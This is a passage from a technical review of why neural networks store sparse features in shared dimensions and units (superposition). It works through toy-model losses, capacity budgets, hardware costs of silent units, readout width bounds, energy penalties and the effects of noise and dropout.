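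| Values when present | Triangle | Opposite pair plus one dedicated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.5p² | 2p² |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.375p² | 0.333p² |

Both arrangements are far better than dropping a feature, which adds a loss of p if the feature's values are on/off and p/3 if they are uniform. The case for sharing dimensions is much stronger than the case for any particular geometry.

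### Trained solutions and proven optima

The phase diagrams show solutions that training reached, and the accompanying theory compares only a few candidates. For three features in two dimensions, for example, Elhage and colleagues left the triangle out of the calculation. As Shi and colleagues point out, neither compares the best possible code overall with the best one without overlap.

Small networks can settle on an inferior arrangement. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) derived the loss of the autoencoder for inputs with exactly one feature present. With six features in two dimensions, a regular hexagon has a loss of 0.048, while a pentagon that leaves out the sixth feature has a loss of 0.069, which is 43% higher. The gradient is zero at both shapes, so training can linger at the worse one. In their experiments,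 the loss plateaued and then dropped suddenly as the arrangement changed. McGrath similarly found that, near a boundary between regimes, a much smaller set of starting weights can lead to the best solution than to an inferior one.

Larger networks seem to come closer to an optimum. In *The Persian Rug*, Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024) trained autoencoders with up to thousands of identical features and separate weights for encoding and readout. They also constructed weights by hand, using the best values available to a solution that treats all features alike, and the trained networks matched the loss of this construction. Replacing the ReLU with any other function applied to each output separately could improve the loss by at most a constant factor.

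Solutions that treat identical features differently can be better in narrow layers, but Cowsik and colleagues' construction does not cover them. In *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the autoencoder on 10,000 equally important and equally common features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow networks dropped some features and represented the rest at nearly equal strength. Wider networks represented more features, until none were left out. At every width tested, the networks represented more features than they had dimensions.

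Dropping a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, while the interference from including it falls as the layer gets wider. Guo and colleagues estimated that these two effects balance when the width m is of the order of k log(d/k), where k is the average number of features present. For their main experiment this is about 265 dimensions, up to a constant factor. An approximate calculation of the optimum reproduced both the transition and the loss of the trained networks. Although rarity reduces the interference from sharing dimensions, the networks dropped the rarest features first when some were more common than others, and they needed more dimensions to represent every feature.

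*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies on/off features with the same kind of ReLU readout. It proves that, for suitable, well-separated directions, the readout will with high probability identify exactly which features are present, as long as the average number present is at most of the order of m/log d. Guaranteeing this for every possible combination is harder, and the paper's result for the most evenly spread directions allows up to the order of √m features at once. Both results show that a shared code can work, but neither shows that it minimises squared error.

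In *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026) proved a result about the best possible loss. They replaced the ReLU with an odd power, tʳ, removed the bias and used feature values symmetric around zero. A power such as t³ suppresses interference because it shrinks small numbers much more than large ones, turning 0.1 into 0.001 but leaving 1 unchanged. They measured how far each code reduces the loss below that of a network that always outputs zero. The best code without overlap and the best linear network both reduce it by an amount of order pm. If there are more than mʳ features and p is below about m⁻ʳ, the best overlapping code reduces it by an amount of order pmʳ. For r = 3, its advantage over the other two grows with the square of the width. In this model, at least, sharing dimensions is an efficiency optimum for very rare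 features, whether or not training finds it.

### Capacity as a limited budget

Scherlis and colleagues obtained an exact rule for who shares by choosing a simpler task. Their inputs are independent features xᵢ with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target is the single number y = Σ vᵢxᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network multiplies the input by W, squares each of its m units, and adds the squares and a bias. With the best bias, the expected squared error is

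(K − 1) Σᵢ (nᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where nᵢ is the squared length of wᵢ, K is the kurtosis of the features, and the last sum runs over all pairs with i ≠ j. The first term penalises giving a feature the wrong weight in the output. The second penalises interference, which adds products xᵢxⱼ that the target does not contain. Kurtosis multiplies only the first term, so a high K makes interference relatively cheap.

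In terms of the capacity Cᵢ defined earlier, the interference involving feature i is nᵢ²/Cᵢ − nᵢ². Substituting this into the error splits it into separate terms, each depending only on one feature's length and capacity. The problem is then to divide a total capacity of at most m among the features, with each Cᵢ between 0 and 1.

The best division of capacity equalises marginal returns among features that share dimensions, meaning that a little extra capacity would reduce the error equally for each of them. Otherwise, moving capacity from a feature with a lower return to one with a higher return would lower the total error. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal return is too low even at zero capacity, and a full dimension if its return is still high enough at a capacity of 1.

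The marginal return of capacity here is 2(nᵢ/Cᵢ)², so nᵢ/Cᵢ must have the same value, L, for every feature that shares. L is the Lagrange multiplier of the budget in the form Scherlis and colleagues use, and a tighter budget makes it larger. Choosing the best length for a given capacity yields

nᵢ/Cᵢ = (K − 1)vᵢ / ((K − 3)Cᵢ + 2)

As Cᵢ goes from 0 to 1, this ratio goes from (K − 1)vᵢ/2 to vᵢ. If K is above 3, the ratio falls, so returns diminish and it can be best to divide a dimension among several features. If K is below 3, the ratio rises, so returns increase and the best allocation gives the m most important features a full dimension each and the others none. At K = 3, returns are constant, and splitting a dimension between equally important features makes no difference.

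Setting the ratio equal to L and solving for capacity gives

Cᵢ = ((K − 1)vᵢ/L − 2) / (K − 3)

which is 0 at vᵢ = 2L/(K − 1) and 1 at vᵢ = L. For K above 3, features therefore share dimensions when their importance lies in the band

2L/(K − 1) < vᵢ < L

A feature that is present with probability 0.1, and has a Gaussian value when present, has K = 30. The band then runs from about 0.07L to L, so the most important sharing feature can matter up to 14.5 times as much as the least important one. Suppose that four such features have importances 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.03, and that the layer has two dimensions. The budget balances at L ≈ 0.70, and all three outcomes appear:

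| Importance | Capacity if present 10% of the time (K = 30) | Capacity if always present (K = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 0 | 0 |

### Sparsity and the fourth moment

The probability p affects this rule only through K. If a feature's value when present is random with mean zero and kurtosis K_z, the kurtosis of the whole feature is K_z/p. Rarer features therefore have higher kurtosis, but how rare they must be for sharing to be worthwhile depends on K_z.

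| Value of the feature | Kurtosis K | Sharing can be optimal when |
|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 when present | 1/p | p < ⅓ |
| Uniform around zero when present | 1.8/p | p < 0.6 |
| Gaussian when present | 3/p | p < 1 |
| Laplace (more extreme values than a Gaussian) when present | 6/p | any p |
| On or off, shifted to mean zero | 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3 | p < 0.21 or p > 0.79 |

A feature whose values follow a Laplace distribution can benefit from sharing a dimension even if it is never absent, because most of its values are small and a few are large. A feature that is absent half the time and otherwise equals +1 or −1 should never share in this model. Checking whether the condition holds in a real network therefore requires measuring the distribution of the features' values as well as how often they are present.

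The threshold of 3 is specific to this task and squared error, and does not carry over unchanged to the autoencoder. In the two-feature example above, sharing was better for on/off features at p = 0.3, where K is only about 1.8. Scherlis and colleagues compared trained versions of both models and found a region of sharing in each, but with different boundaries. With six features in three dimensions, a feature orders of magnitude more important than the others still shared dimensions in the autoencoder, but had its own dimension in their model.

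### From shared dimensions to shared units

The hidden layer of the basic autoencoder is linear and has no privileged basis, so it shows features sharing dimensions rather than individual units. To study units, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the hidden layer and trained networks with ten features and five units, keeping the lowest-loss network out of 1,000 at each level of sparsity. Many features then lined up with units. The units were selective when features were common, but more of them became polysemantic as features became rarer. Some networks contained both kinds.

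This evidence is weaker than the evidence for shared dimensions, because the hidden ReLU isn't useful when the task is only to copy the input. When the hidden units were given a bias, the network shifted them into the range where a ReLU is linear, which removes the reason for features to line up with units. The loss also doesn't penalise activity, though Elhage and colleagues mention that the need to save energy might favour dedicated neurons in a brain.

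How many features a unit must respond to also depends on how the shared directions are grouped. Scherlis and colleagues proved that any arrangement that uses the whole capacity budget divides into blocks, with features in different blocks at right angles. An opposite pair is a block of two features in one dimension, so a single unit can carry it alone. The autoencoder tends to form small blocks like this, while the best solution to the squared task puts all the sharing features into one large block, where each typically affects many units. Two networks can therefore have the same amount of shared capacity but very different numbers of unrelated features per unit.

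### Features that occur together

All of these calculations assume that features occur independently. Real features are often correlated. For example, a text that mentions guitars is more likely than average to mention drums. Correlation changes the expected error in the two-feature example even if p stays the same. If both features are on with probability c, the opposite-direction code makes an error of 2 on those inputs, so its expected error is 2c.

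If the features usually occur together, giving them the same direction is better. The layer then holds h = f₁ + f₂, and the readout estimates each feature as h/2. This is exact when both are on or both are off. When only one is on, each estimate is wrong by ½, so the expected error is p − c. A third option is to store f₁ exactly and use it to make the best guess about f₂. At p = 0.1, the errors are as follows.

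| Probability that both are on | Opposite directions | Same direction | One stored, the other predicted from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (never together) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.089 |
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.072 |
| 0.1 (always together) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The features are equally sparse in every row, but the best code changes. Opposite directions are better than a common direction when c is below p/3, meaning that each feature is active less than a third of the time the other is. So low p alone does not guarantee that a given overlap causes little error.

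Elhage and colleagues saw similar behaviour in trained networks. Features that rarely occurred together tended to point in opposite directions. Correlated features were at right angles to each other when there was room, and close together when there was not. With even less room, the network merged a correlated pair into a single direction that represented their sum.

The word-compressing network of Prieto and colleagues was this same autoencoder. Its features were the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding very common ones such as prepositions. Each input recorded which of these words occurred in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. Because the features are known in advance, researchers can check how well the network recovers each one.

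Overlap can help in this setting because correlated features carry information about one another. In the extreme case, all combinations of d features that occur lie in a space of only m dimensions. A linear network can then reconstruct every feature perfectly by projecting onto that space. Part of each feature's value comes from its own direction, and interference from the other features supplies the rest. Real text only approximates this case, so some harmful interference remains for the ReLU to remove.

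When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network recovered almost nothing of it. In real passages, the network recovered more than half of the word's variance, and the surrounding words improved the estimate in 81% of the passages that contained it. When similar surroundings occurred without the word, a negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal. The representations of the month names also overlapped, but a linear readout recovered 98% of their variance. Features like these are recovered accurately because they are correlated, and they do not need the ReLU that made sharing dimensions worthwhile for independent features.

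Networks rely more on correlations between features when they have fewer dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on 12 artificial features whose correlations formed a ring, like those of the months. With fewer than 6 dimensions, the ReLU network arranged the features in a circle, as a linear network would. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with 12 it gave every feature its own direction. In the text experiment, words with related meanings formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800.

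The clusters at 800 dimensions returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, which penalises large weights. Filtering out interference requires directions of about unit length, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of represented features. Projecting onto a shared space requires a sum of only m, the number of hidden dimensions. Weight decay therefore favours projection, which exploits correlation. Whether the clusters are an optimum or an artefact depends on whether small weights are part of the objective. If only reconstruction counts, the clusters are an artefact provided that a network without them reconstructs the text at least as well.

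## What a unit costs, silent or active

The comparisons so far have mostly limited the number of dimensions and ignored other resources. A real network also uses arithmetic, memory and energy for each unit, and a unit that serves one rare feature is silent on almost every input. As with neurons, whether rare features should have their own units therefore depends heavily on how much of these resources a silent unit uses.

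### Silent units on dense hardware

A unit that receives n inputs and passes its output to n units in the next layer has 2n weights. Each input to the network requires 2n multiplications for that unit, n to compute its value and n to pass it on. Ordinary "dense" software carries out all of them even when the unit's value is zero, so a silent unit takes as much time and memory as an active one.

*Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) measured the power that processors draw while multiplying large matrices, some of them containing many zeros. Power depended less on the values themselves than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next, and the hardware did not switch anything off for zeros. The processor drew its full rated power on a checkerboard pattern in which half of the entries were zero. It drew less on matrices that were almost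 entirely zero, so long silent stretches save some energy, but not time or memory.

If firing takes no more energy than silence, most of the energy argument for sparse activity disappears. Levy and Baxter's formula then gives a best firing probability of one half. In Attwell and Laughlin's example of 100 conditions, only the number of neurons would matter, so the code with 10 neurons would use less energy than the one with 100. On dense hardware, each extra unit uses energy even when silent, which makes sharing units among features more attractive.

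### If only active units cost anything

Elhage and colleagues object to their own efficiency argument on the grounds that arithmetic is the fundamental constraint, and that the number of units is a proxy for it that happens to work in common architectures. Superposition could therefore be the best use of a fixed number of units but not of a fixed amount of arithmetic.

In an extreme case, only active units require computation. A network could then replace a polysemantic unit with a dedicated unit for each of its features. When one of the features is present, one unit is active either way, so the amount of computation is the same. Dedicated units require more only when several of the features occur together, and on those inputs the features would have interfered with each other in the polysemantic unit.

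A small calculation shows how cheap silence has to be for this to work. Suppose a unit responds to ten independent features, each present on 1% of inputs. It is active on 9.6% of inputs, while ten dedicated units would have an average of 0.1 units active. If an active unit costs 1 and a silent one costs s, the average costs are:

| Cost of a silent unit, s | One shared unit | Ten dedicated units | Ratio |
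|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.186 | 1.09 | 5.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.105 | 0.199 | 1.9 |
| 0.001 | 0.097 | 0.110 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 0.096 | 0.1 | 1.05 |

Dedicated units are nearly as efficient as a shared one only when s is well below the probability of each feature, which is a demanding condition for very rare features. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people whose names presumably make up less than one in a million tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes. A dedicated unit for such a person would be competitive only if it used far less than a millionth as much computation when silent as when active. Even if silent units required no arithmetic, ten dedicated units with the same connections as the shared one would need ten times as many weights.

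Mixture-of-experts models partly achieve this kind of saving. They group units into blocks, called experts, and run only a few on each input. Units for German text, for example, don't need to run on French text. A model that runs a tenth of its blocks can have about ten times as many units for a similar amount of arithmetic, as long as the units needed together are in the same blocks. Elhage and colleagues predicted that these models would have less superposition, but Shi and colleagues found no direct test of the prediction.

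Elhage and colleagues also compared types of superposition by how much each reduced the loss relative to how often units were active. In these preliminary comparisons, superposition was not optimal, although it approached the performance of dedicated dimensions in the limit. They gave no protocol or figures, so the argument rests mainly on replacing one shared unit with several dedicated ones.

### How much current software saves

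Trained networks have many silent units. *To 2:4 Sparsity and Beyond* (2026) reports that, with activation functions such as the ReLU, more than 90% of a layer's activations can be zero with no notable loss of accuracy. Skipping these zeros is difficult. Some processors multiply faster when two of every four neighbouring values are zero, but the zeros in a layer's activations do not naturally fall into this pattern. Even if they did, the processor would skip only half of the values.

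Programs that skip zeros wherever they occur have very low efficiency, which *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes to memory bottlenecks and an uneven division of work across the processor. Silent units are particularly hard to skip because different units are silent on different inputs, so their positions aren't known in advance.

*Model Casting and Low-Parameter Gating* (2026) measured the speedups from such programs on a 5.8-billion-parameter model. The speedups with 90% of units silent give a rough estimate of s. If running time is proportional to the total cost of all units, a speedup of g means that 0.1 + 0.9s = 1/g.

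| Processor | Type of gate | Speedup | Implied cost of a silent unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | Standard | 2.06 | 0.43 |
| GPU | Low-parameter | 3.31 | 0.22 |
| CPU | Standard | 1.53 | 0.62 |
| CPU | Low-parameter | 1.88 | 0.48 |

These estimates include any fixed overhead, so they probably overstate the processing that silent units require. Some processing is unavoidable, however, because the network must first determine which units are silent. In these layers a gate does this, and a standard gate uses a third of the layer's weights, so skipping everything else would make the layer at most three times as fast. The low-parameter gate reduces this initial work, and with it the layer ran 3.9 times as fast on the GPU when 95% of the units were silent.

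Memory traffic is harder to reduce when many inputs are processed at once, because the processor can avoid loading a unit's weights only if the unit is silent on every input in the batch. If each unit is active on a random 10% of inputs, about 3% of units are silent throughout a batch of 32. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that earlier work reported speedups on operations limited by memory traffic, and on older devices. The paper's own programs exploit irregular zeros in large batches, where arithmetic is the bottleneck, and save resources in both training and inference.

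The resource use of silent units is therefore falling, but at 0.2 it is still far above the 0.001 at which dedicated units became competitive in the example. On current hardware, sharing units among rare features still saves arithmetic and weights as well as width.

### The width each readout needs

The width a shared code can save depends on the readout and on k, the number of features active at once. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) studied layers from which one linear map must recover all d features, each to within an error of ε, for every possible combination of k active features. They proved that a width of order k² log d is enough and that a width of order (k²/log k) log(d/k) is necessary.

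The sufficient width follows from choosing random directions. If every pair of directions has an inner product below ε/k, then k active features cause a total error of at most ε. In about (log d)/μ² dimensions, d random unit vectors can have pairwise inner products of at most μ. Setting μ = ε/k gives a width of k² log d, up to a factor that depends on ε.

To show that a much narrower layer cannot work, Garg and colleagues consider the table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1. Its rank cannot exceed the width m, and a low-rank table with such a diagonal must have large entries elsewhere. If m is too small, some readout therefore responds too strongly to at least 2k other features. At least k of those responses have the same sign, so activating k of the features with the same sign together produces an error larger than ε.

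Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout does not avoid this limit. Garg and colleagues proved the same lower bound for on/off features when the readout only has to detect whether each feature is present. A ReLU with a bias never reverses the order of its inputs, so it cannot separate cases that the linear map has put in the wrong order. This is consistent with the earlier examples in which a ReLU made sharing worthwhile, because those used average squared error, whereas this bound applies to readouts that must work for every combination of k features.

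A readout needs less width if it searches for a sparse explanation of the layer's activity, by finding the feature values with the smallest total magnitude that reproduce h exactly. With suitable directions, this recovers every combination of k features in a width of the order of k log(d/k). It requires more arithmetic, because a typical search repeats the same steps many times, multiplying each time by the m × d matrix of directions and by its transpose.

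Networks may not need a guarantee for every combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, showed that a linear readout succeeds with high probability on a given set of k active features in a width of the order of k log d. With random directions, positive and negative interference partly cancel, so the typical error grows with √k instead of k. Without noise, a sufficient width is

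m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2d/δ)

where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The earlier results of Ivanitskiy and colleagues on ReLU readouts had a similar gap between what works with high probability and what they could guarantee for every combination.

The gap is large in practice. The table below assumes a million features, an error below ½ and, for the high-probability result, a failure probability of 1%. The first two width columns come from the constants in the two proofs, and smaller widths might also work. The last column omits a constant factor.

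| Features active, k | Linear, every combination | Linear, high probability | Sparse search, k ln(d/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22,000 | 1,500 | 115 |
| 30 | 199,000 | 4,600 | 312 |
| 100 | 2,210,000 | 15,300 | 921 |

With 100 active features, this construction, which covers every combination, needs more dimensions than there are features, so giving each feature its own dimension would be better. The high-probability result still allows about 65 features per dimension. Vompa confirmed in simulations with up to 4,096 features that a closely related approximation predicts failure rates well when failures are rare. The high-probability result assumes that directions are random and independent of the feature values. If features that often occur together also have overlapping directions, their interference may not cancel.

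### Bits and readout weights

Sharing dimensions does not increase the number of distinguishable states a layer can have. Shi and colleagues point out that if each unit's value lies between −R and R, and the network can distinguish values δ apart, a layer of m units has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable states. A shared code uses these states to represent combinations of more features, which works because sparsity greatly reduces the number of combinations that occur.

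Choosing which 10 of a million features are present takes about 178 bits. Twelve units that store 16 bits each could hold that much, while the high-probability result for a linear readout requires about 1,500 dimensions. Most of the layer's width therefore goes to making the features easy to read with simple operations, rather than to storing the bits.

A narrow layer can also require a very large readout. Recovering d features separately from m units takes d × m weights, or about 1.5 billion for a million features and 1,500 units. If each feature had its own unit, this readout would be unnecessary. Garg and colleagues note that the next layer of a real network has far fewer units than there are features, so it cannot extract them all individually. The saving in width is therefore most useful when later layers need only a limited number of features or combinations of them.

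### An energy penalty with units that cannot go below zero

Suppose there are enough units for every feature, and activity either uses energy, as in a brain, or is penalised during training. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) showed that selective units can then be optimal for a reason unrelated to interference. Firing rates and ReLU outputs cannot be negative, so a unit that represents a quantity with negative values must add an offset, which adds to the energy use or penalty on every input.

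Take two independent features, e₁ and e₂, each uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. Two selective units can represent them as

z₁ = 1 + e₁, z₂ = 1 + e₂

The offset of 1 is the smallest that keeps each unit from going negative. Rotating the code by 45 degrees gives

z₁ = √2 + (e₁ + e₂)/√2, z₂ = √2 + (e₁ − e₂)/√2

The offset has to be √2 because e₁ and e₂ can both be −1, which makes (e₁ + e₂)/√2 equal to −√2. The second unit reaches the same minimum when e₁ is −1 and e₂ is 1.

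Each feature has variance ⅓, and the rotation does not change the total variance. The average squared activity is 1² + 1² + ⅔, or about 2.67, for the selective units and 2 + 2 + ⅔, or about 4.67, for the rotated units. At any angle θ, the squared offset of each unit is 1 + |sin 2θ|, so energy is lowest when each unit represents only one feature.

Whittington and colleagues proved this for any number of independent features with equal variance and the same symmetric range, provided the code is linear apart from its offsets and its total variance is fixed. They then trained small linear networks on data that mixed six such features. Networks with nonnegative units and penalties on both activity and weights learned selective units, but removing any one of these constraints produced mixed units. Without the weight penalty, a network could make its activity tiny and compensate with huge readout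 weights. A penalty that favoured sparse activity did not have the same effect.

The theorem does not extend to nonlinear codes, as a later correction to the paper shows with a counterexample. It uses four units to hold the positive and negative parts of the two rotated quantities:

ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v), where u = (e₁ + e₂)/√2 and v = (e₁ − e₂)/√2

Subtracting the second unit from the first recovers u, and the other pair recovers v. No unit needs an offset. The units' average squared activity is ⅔, half that of the best linear code with four units and readout weights of the same overall size, even though every unit responds to both features.

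Without the rotation, the same construction gives four selective units that hold the positive and negative parts of e₁ and e₂. Their average squared activity is also ⅔, and the correction proves that no nonnegative code with the same number of units and the same size of readout weights can have a lower average. Selective and polysemantic units are therefore equally efficient in this case, and which kind a network learns would depend on its training.

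Unlike a penalty on squared activity, a penalty on total activity favours one code over the other, but which one depends on how the features are distributed. If they are uniformly distributed, it favours the rotated units, whose total activity averages 0.94, compared with 1 for the selective units. If each feature is absent on most inputs, usually at most one is present. When one is present, the selective code has one active unit and the rotated code has two, each 0.71 times as active. The rotated code's total activity is then about 41% higher, so the penalty favours the selective units.

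### When extreme values never coincide

The offset argument depends on the range of the features. In the first example, mixing was inefficient because both features could reach −1 on the same input. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues showed in *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) that mixing can be more efficient than separating the features when such combinations never occur.

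Suppose two features a and b each range from −1 to 1, but |a| + |b| is never more than 1. Selective units need offsets of 1 to keep their activity from going negative, because each feature reaches −1 on some inputs. The rotated quantities (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2 never go below −1/√2, so their offsets need only be about 0.71. If all allowed combinations of a and b are equally likely, the average total squared activity is 2.33 for the two selective units and 1.33 for the two rotated ones.

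Cutting off less of each corner shows where the change happens. Suppose |a| + |b| is at most t and the distribution is symmetric enough for the features to be uncorrelated. The squared offsets are then as follows.

| Limit on \|a\| + \|b\|, t | Sum of squared offsets, selective | Sum of squared offsets, rotated | Code with less energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (all combinations occur) | 2 | 4 | Selective |
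| 1.41 | 2 | 2 | Tie |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Rotated |

Dorrell and colleagues derived an exact test of whether selective units are optimal for any number of features, based on the features' correlations and which combinations of extreme values occur. For two uncorrelated features that range from −1 to 1, selective units are optimal if the smallest convex shape containing all the data also contains the unit circle. Correlated features can still favour selective units if every combination of their extreme values sometimes occurs.

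They also tested the idea in nonlinear networks. In one task, the network had to report which region of an image contained a single lit pixel and where the pixel was within that region. With a ReLU and penalties on activity and weights, different units represented region and position when the data included every combination of the two. Removing the extreme combinations made the units increasingly mixed. Removing combinations along the diagonal did not, and correlations that left the extremes in place had a smaller effect.

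The exact test can be very sensitive to individual data points. In one linear example, removing one point changed the optimal code from selective to mixed, because a linear code must keep its units nonnegative on every input, however rare. A ReLU network that tolerates occasional errors could use a smaller offset and let the ReLU set the few negative values to zero. The optimal code would then also depend on how often extreme combinations occur.

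As in the first example, selective units use less energy when features are rare and either on or off. If two independent features are each present with probability 0.1, selective units have an average total squared activity of 0.2. They need no offset because they are silent when their features are absent. After a 45-degree rotation, one unit represents (f₁ − f₂)/√2 and needs an offset of 0.71, which keeps it active even on the many inputs where neither feature is present. The average total squared activity rises to 0.7. The advantage of selective units grows as features become rarer, although rarity favours sharing when dimensions are scarce.

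All of these results assume enough units to represent every feature. The theorem from Dorrell and colleagues requires more units than features, and both theories require an exact linear readout of every feature, which is impossible when independent features outnumber units. They therefore explain why a layer with spare units might be selective, but do not show that selective units are best in a layer with too few. When Elhage and colleagues penalised hidden activity in toy networks with too few units, superposition disappeared but the loss increased. They interpreted the penalty as removing features below a certain level of importance.

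## How noise changes the best code

The comparisons so far mostly assume that a layer's activity reaches the readout exactly as computed. In practice, the input may be noisy, units may fluctuate or fail, and each unit can take only a limited number of values. These disturbances favour different codes, so whether noise makes shared units more or less efficient depends on where it enters the network.

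### Compression without noise

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, began with the noiseless case and calculated how few units could carry a set of sparse features. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, and that its value takes B bits to specify when it is present. On average, the value then takes pB bits. Specifying whether the feature is present takes another H(p) bits, where H(p) is the same function as in Barlow's model of a nerve fibre. If each unit can also hold B bits, the smallest possible number of units per feature is

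R = p + H(p)/B

With 32-bit values and p = 0.1, R is 0.115, so 1,000 features could fit into about 115 units. R is roughly equal to p, the fraction of features that are active. The approximation gets worse as features become rarer, because it takes more bits per active feature to specify which ones are present. At p = 0.00001, R is 56% larger than p.

Marshall and Kirchner compared this limit with Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder results. As features became rarer, the number of dimensions per feature in the trained networks fell roughly as R predicts. The main deviations were at the plateaus described earlier, such as the one at ½. Marshall and Kirchner call these regimes "sticky" and describe their codes as highly robust but suboptimal.

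The match is only weak evidence that the networks were close to an optimum. R allows any method of encoding and decoding, while the autoencoder has a linear encoder and a simple ReLU readout. As shown earlier, simple readouts can require far more units than are needed to store the information. R also depends on the assumption that hidden units are as precise as the input values. If each hidden unit could hold twice as many bits, R would be half as large.

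A code close to the limit could also be impossible to read in practice. Marshall and Kirchner describe a network that computes an exponential in modular arithmetic, which is easy to calculate but believed to be infeasible to invert for large numbers. If the last layer keeps only the information needed for the output, recovering the input from that layer would require solving the discrete logarithm problem. Some encryption systems rely on this problem being hard.

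### Limited precision

As the earlier lookup-table example suggests, a single unit could store any number of features if its precision were unlimited. A unit whose value lies between −1 and 1 needs 256 levels to represent eight on/off features if every combination can occur, and an error of 0.004 can turn one level into another. If at most one feature is ever present, nine levels are enough, and the unit tolerates errors of up to 0.125. Sparse features can therefore share a unit that is about 32 times less precise. Most of them are still difficult to read out, because each corresponds to a narrow band of values away from the ends of the range, and a single ReLU cannot pick out such a band.

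Numerical precision is unlikely to be the main limit on linear readouts in current networks. A common 16-bit format, bfloat16, rounds each value by at most about 0.4%. If feature directions are random, the resulting error in a linear readout is typically less than 0.4% of the interference from other active features. Formats with only a few bits per value would let fewer features share the same dimensions.

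### Losing units to dropout

Dropout is a training method that sets a random fraction D of a layer's units to zero at each step, so the network has to learn to work with units missing. It is normally switched off after training. Marshall and Kirchner treat dropout as noise that destroys information.

Let C be the noiseless capacity of a layer. If the code has no redundancy, each dropout layer removes a fraction D of the remaining information, so C(1 − D)^N is left after N layers. An error-correcting code spreads a smaller message, of about C(1 − D) bits, across the units so that the whole message can be recovered from those that survive dropout. The next layer can then recover the message and spread it out again before more units are lost, so in principle the message can pass through any number of layers.

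| Dropout layers, N | Unprotected, D = 0.1 | Error-correcting, D = 0.1 | Unprotected, D = 0.5 | Error-correcting, D = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% | 3% | 50% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 0.1% | 50% |

Sharing units between features can provide this protection. Suppose three units hold f₁, f₂ and f₁ + f₂. If any one of them is lost, the other two determine both features. Giving each feature two dedicated units provides the same guarantee but takes four units. With 10% dropout, the chance of losing at least one feature is 2.8% for the three-unit code and 2% for the four-unit code, compared with 19% for two units without redundancy.

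This example assumes that the readout can identify which unit is missing. To prove the capacity result, Marshall and Kirchner compare dropout with an erasure channel, which either delivers a symbol intact or marks it as lost. A dropped unit has no such mark and looks the same as one whose value is zero. Their construction avoids the ambiguity by never using zero in a message. This has almost no drawback if a unit has many equally useful values, but sparse features are zero most of the time. Adding an offset to every unit would solve the problem, but it would keep units active when their features are absent.

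Marshall and Kirchner call a code "polysemantic" when different inputs activate overlapping sets of units, and they class superposition as a subtype. In their dropout argument, however, "superposition" refers to a dense code that loses information, while "polysemantic" refers to a redundant code that recovers it. Their claim that polysemantic codes withstand dropout is therefore about redundancy, and it does not imply that dropout favours superposition in the sense of Prieto and colleagues. Dropout reduces how much information a fixed number of units can carry.

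Nor does redundancy require polysemantic units. Suppose that d uncorrelated features, each with mean 0 and variance 1, have directions at right angles in a layer of m units. A linear readout takes the inner product with each direction and divides by 1 − D to compensate for the missing units. The average squared error per feature due to dropout is then at least

(D / (1 − D)) · (d/m)

A code reaches this minimum if it spreads the features' total squared weight evenly over the units. Copying each feature onto m/d selective units does this, and so does mixing all the features evenly across all the units. With 20% dropout and four units per feature, the error is 0.0625 either way. Polysemantic units can do better only if the readout combines the surviving units in a more sophisticated way, as in the three-unit example.

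Marshall and Kirchner found signs of redundancy in trained networks. In a very deep network trained to preserve its input under dropout, the estimated information about the input did not decay exponentially from layer to layer. They also trained an image autoencoder with different amounts of dropout and measured how much the activity varied along each of its principal directions. With more dropout, the variance generally fell more steeply from one direction to the next, as expected if the units carried overlapping information. This measurement cannot show whether the units were polysemantic, because rotating a layer's axes leaves the variances unchanged. Many copies of a few selective units would also produce a steep decline.

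### Noise in the input

Bricken and colleagues studied the effect of noise in a network's input. Their main network was an autoencoder with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, using either the 3,072 pixel values of each image or a 256-number summary from another network. They added Gaussian noise to each input and trained the network to reconstruct the clean version. The loss did not penalise activity.

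Noise nevertheless adds terms to the expected loss that have a similar effect. Suppose a ReLU unit's total input is z without noise, and the noise adds a random amount with standard deviation 1. The average change in the unit's output depends on z as follows.

| Input without noise, z | Output without noise | Average shift due to noise | Average squared change due to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
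| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.008 | 0.96 |

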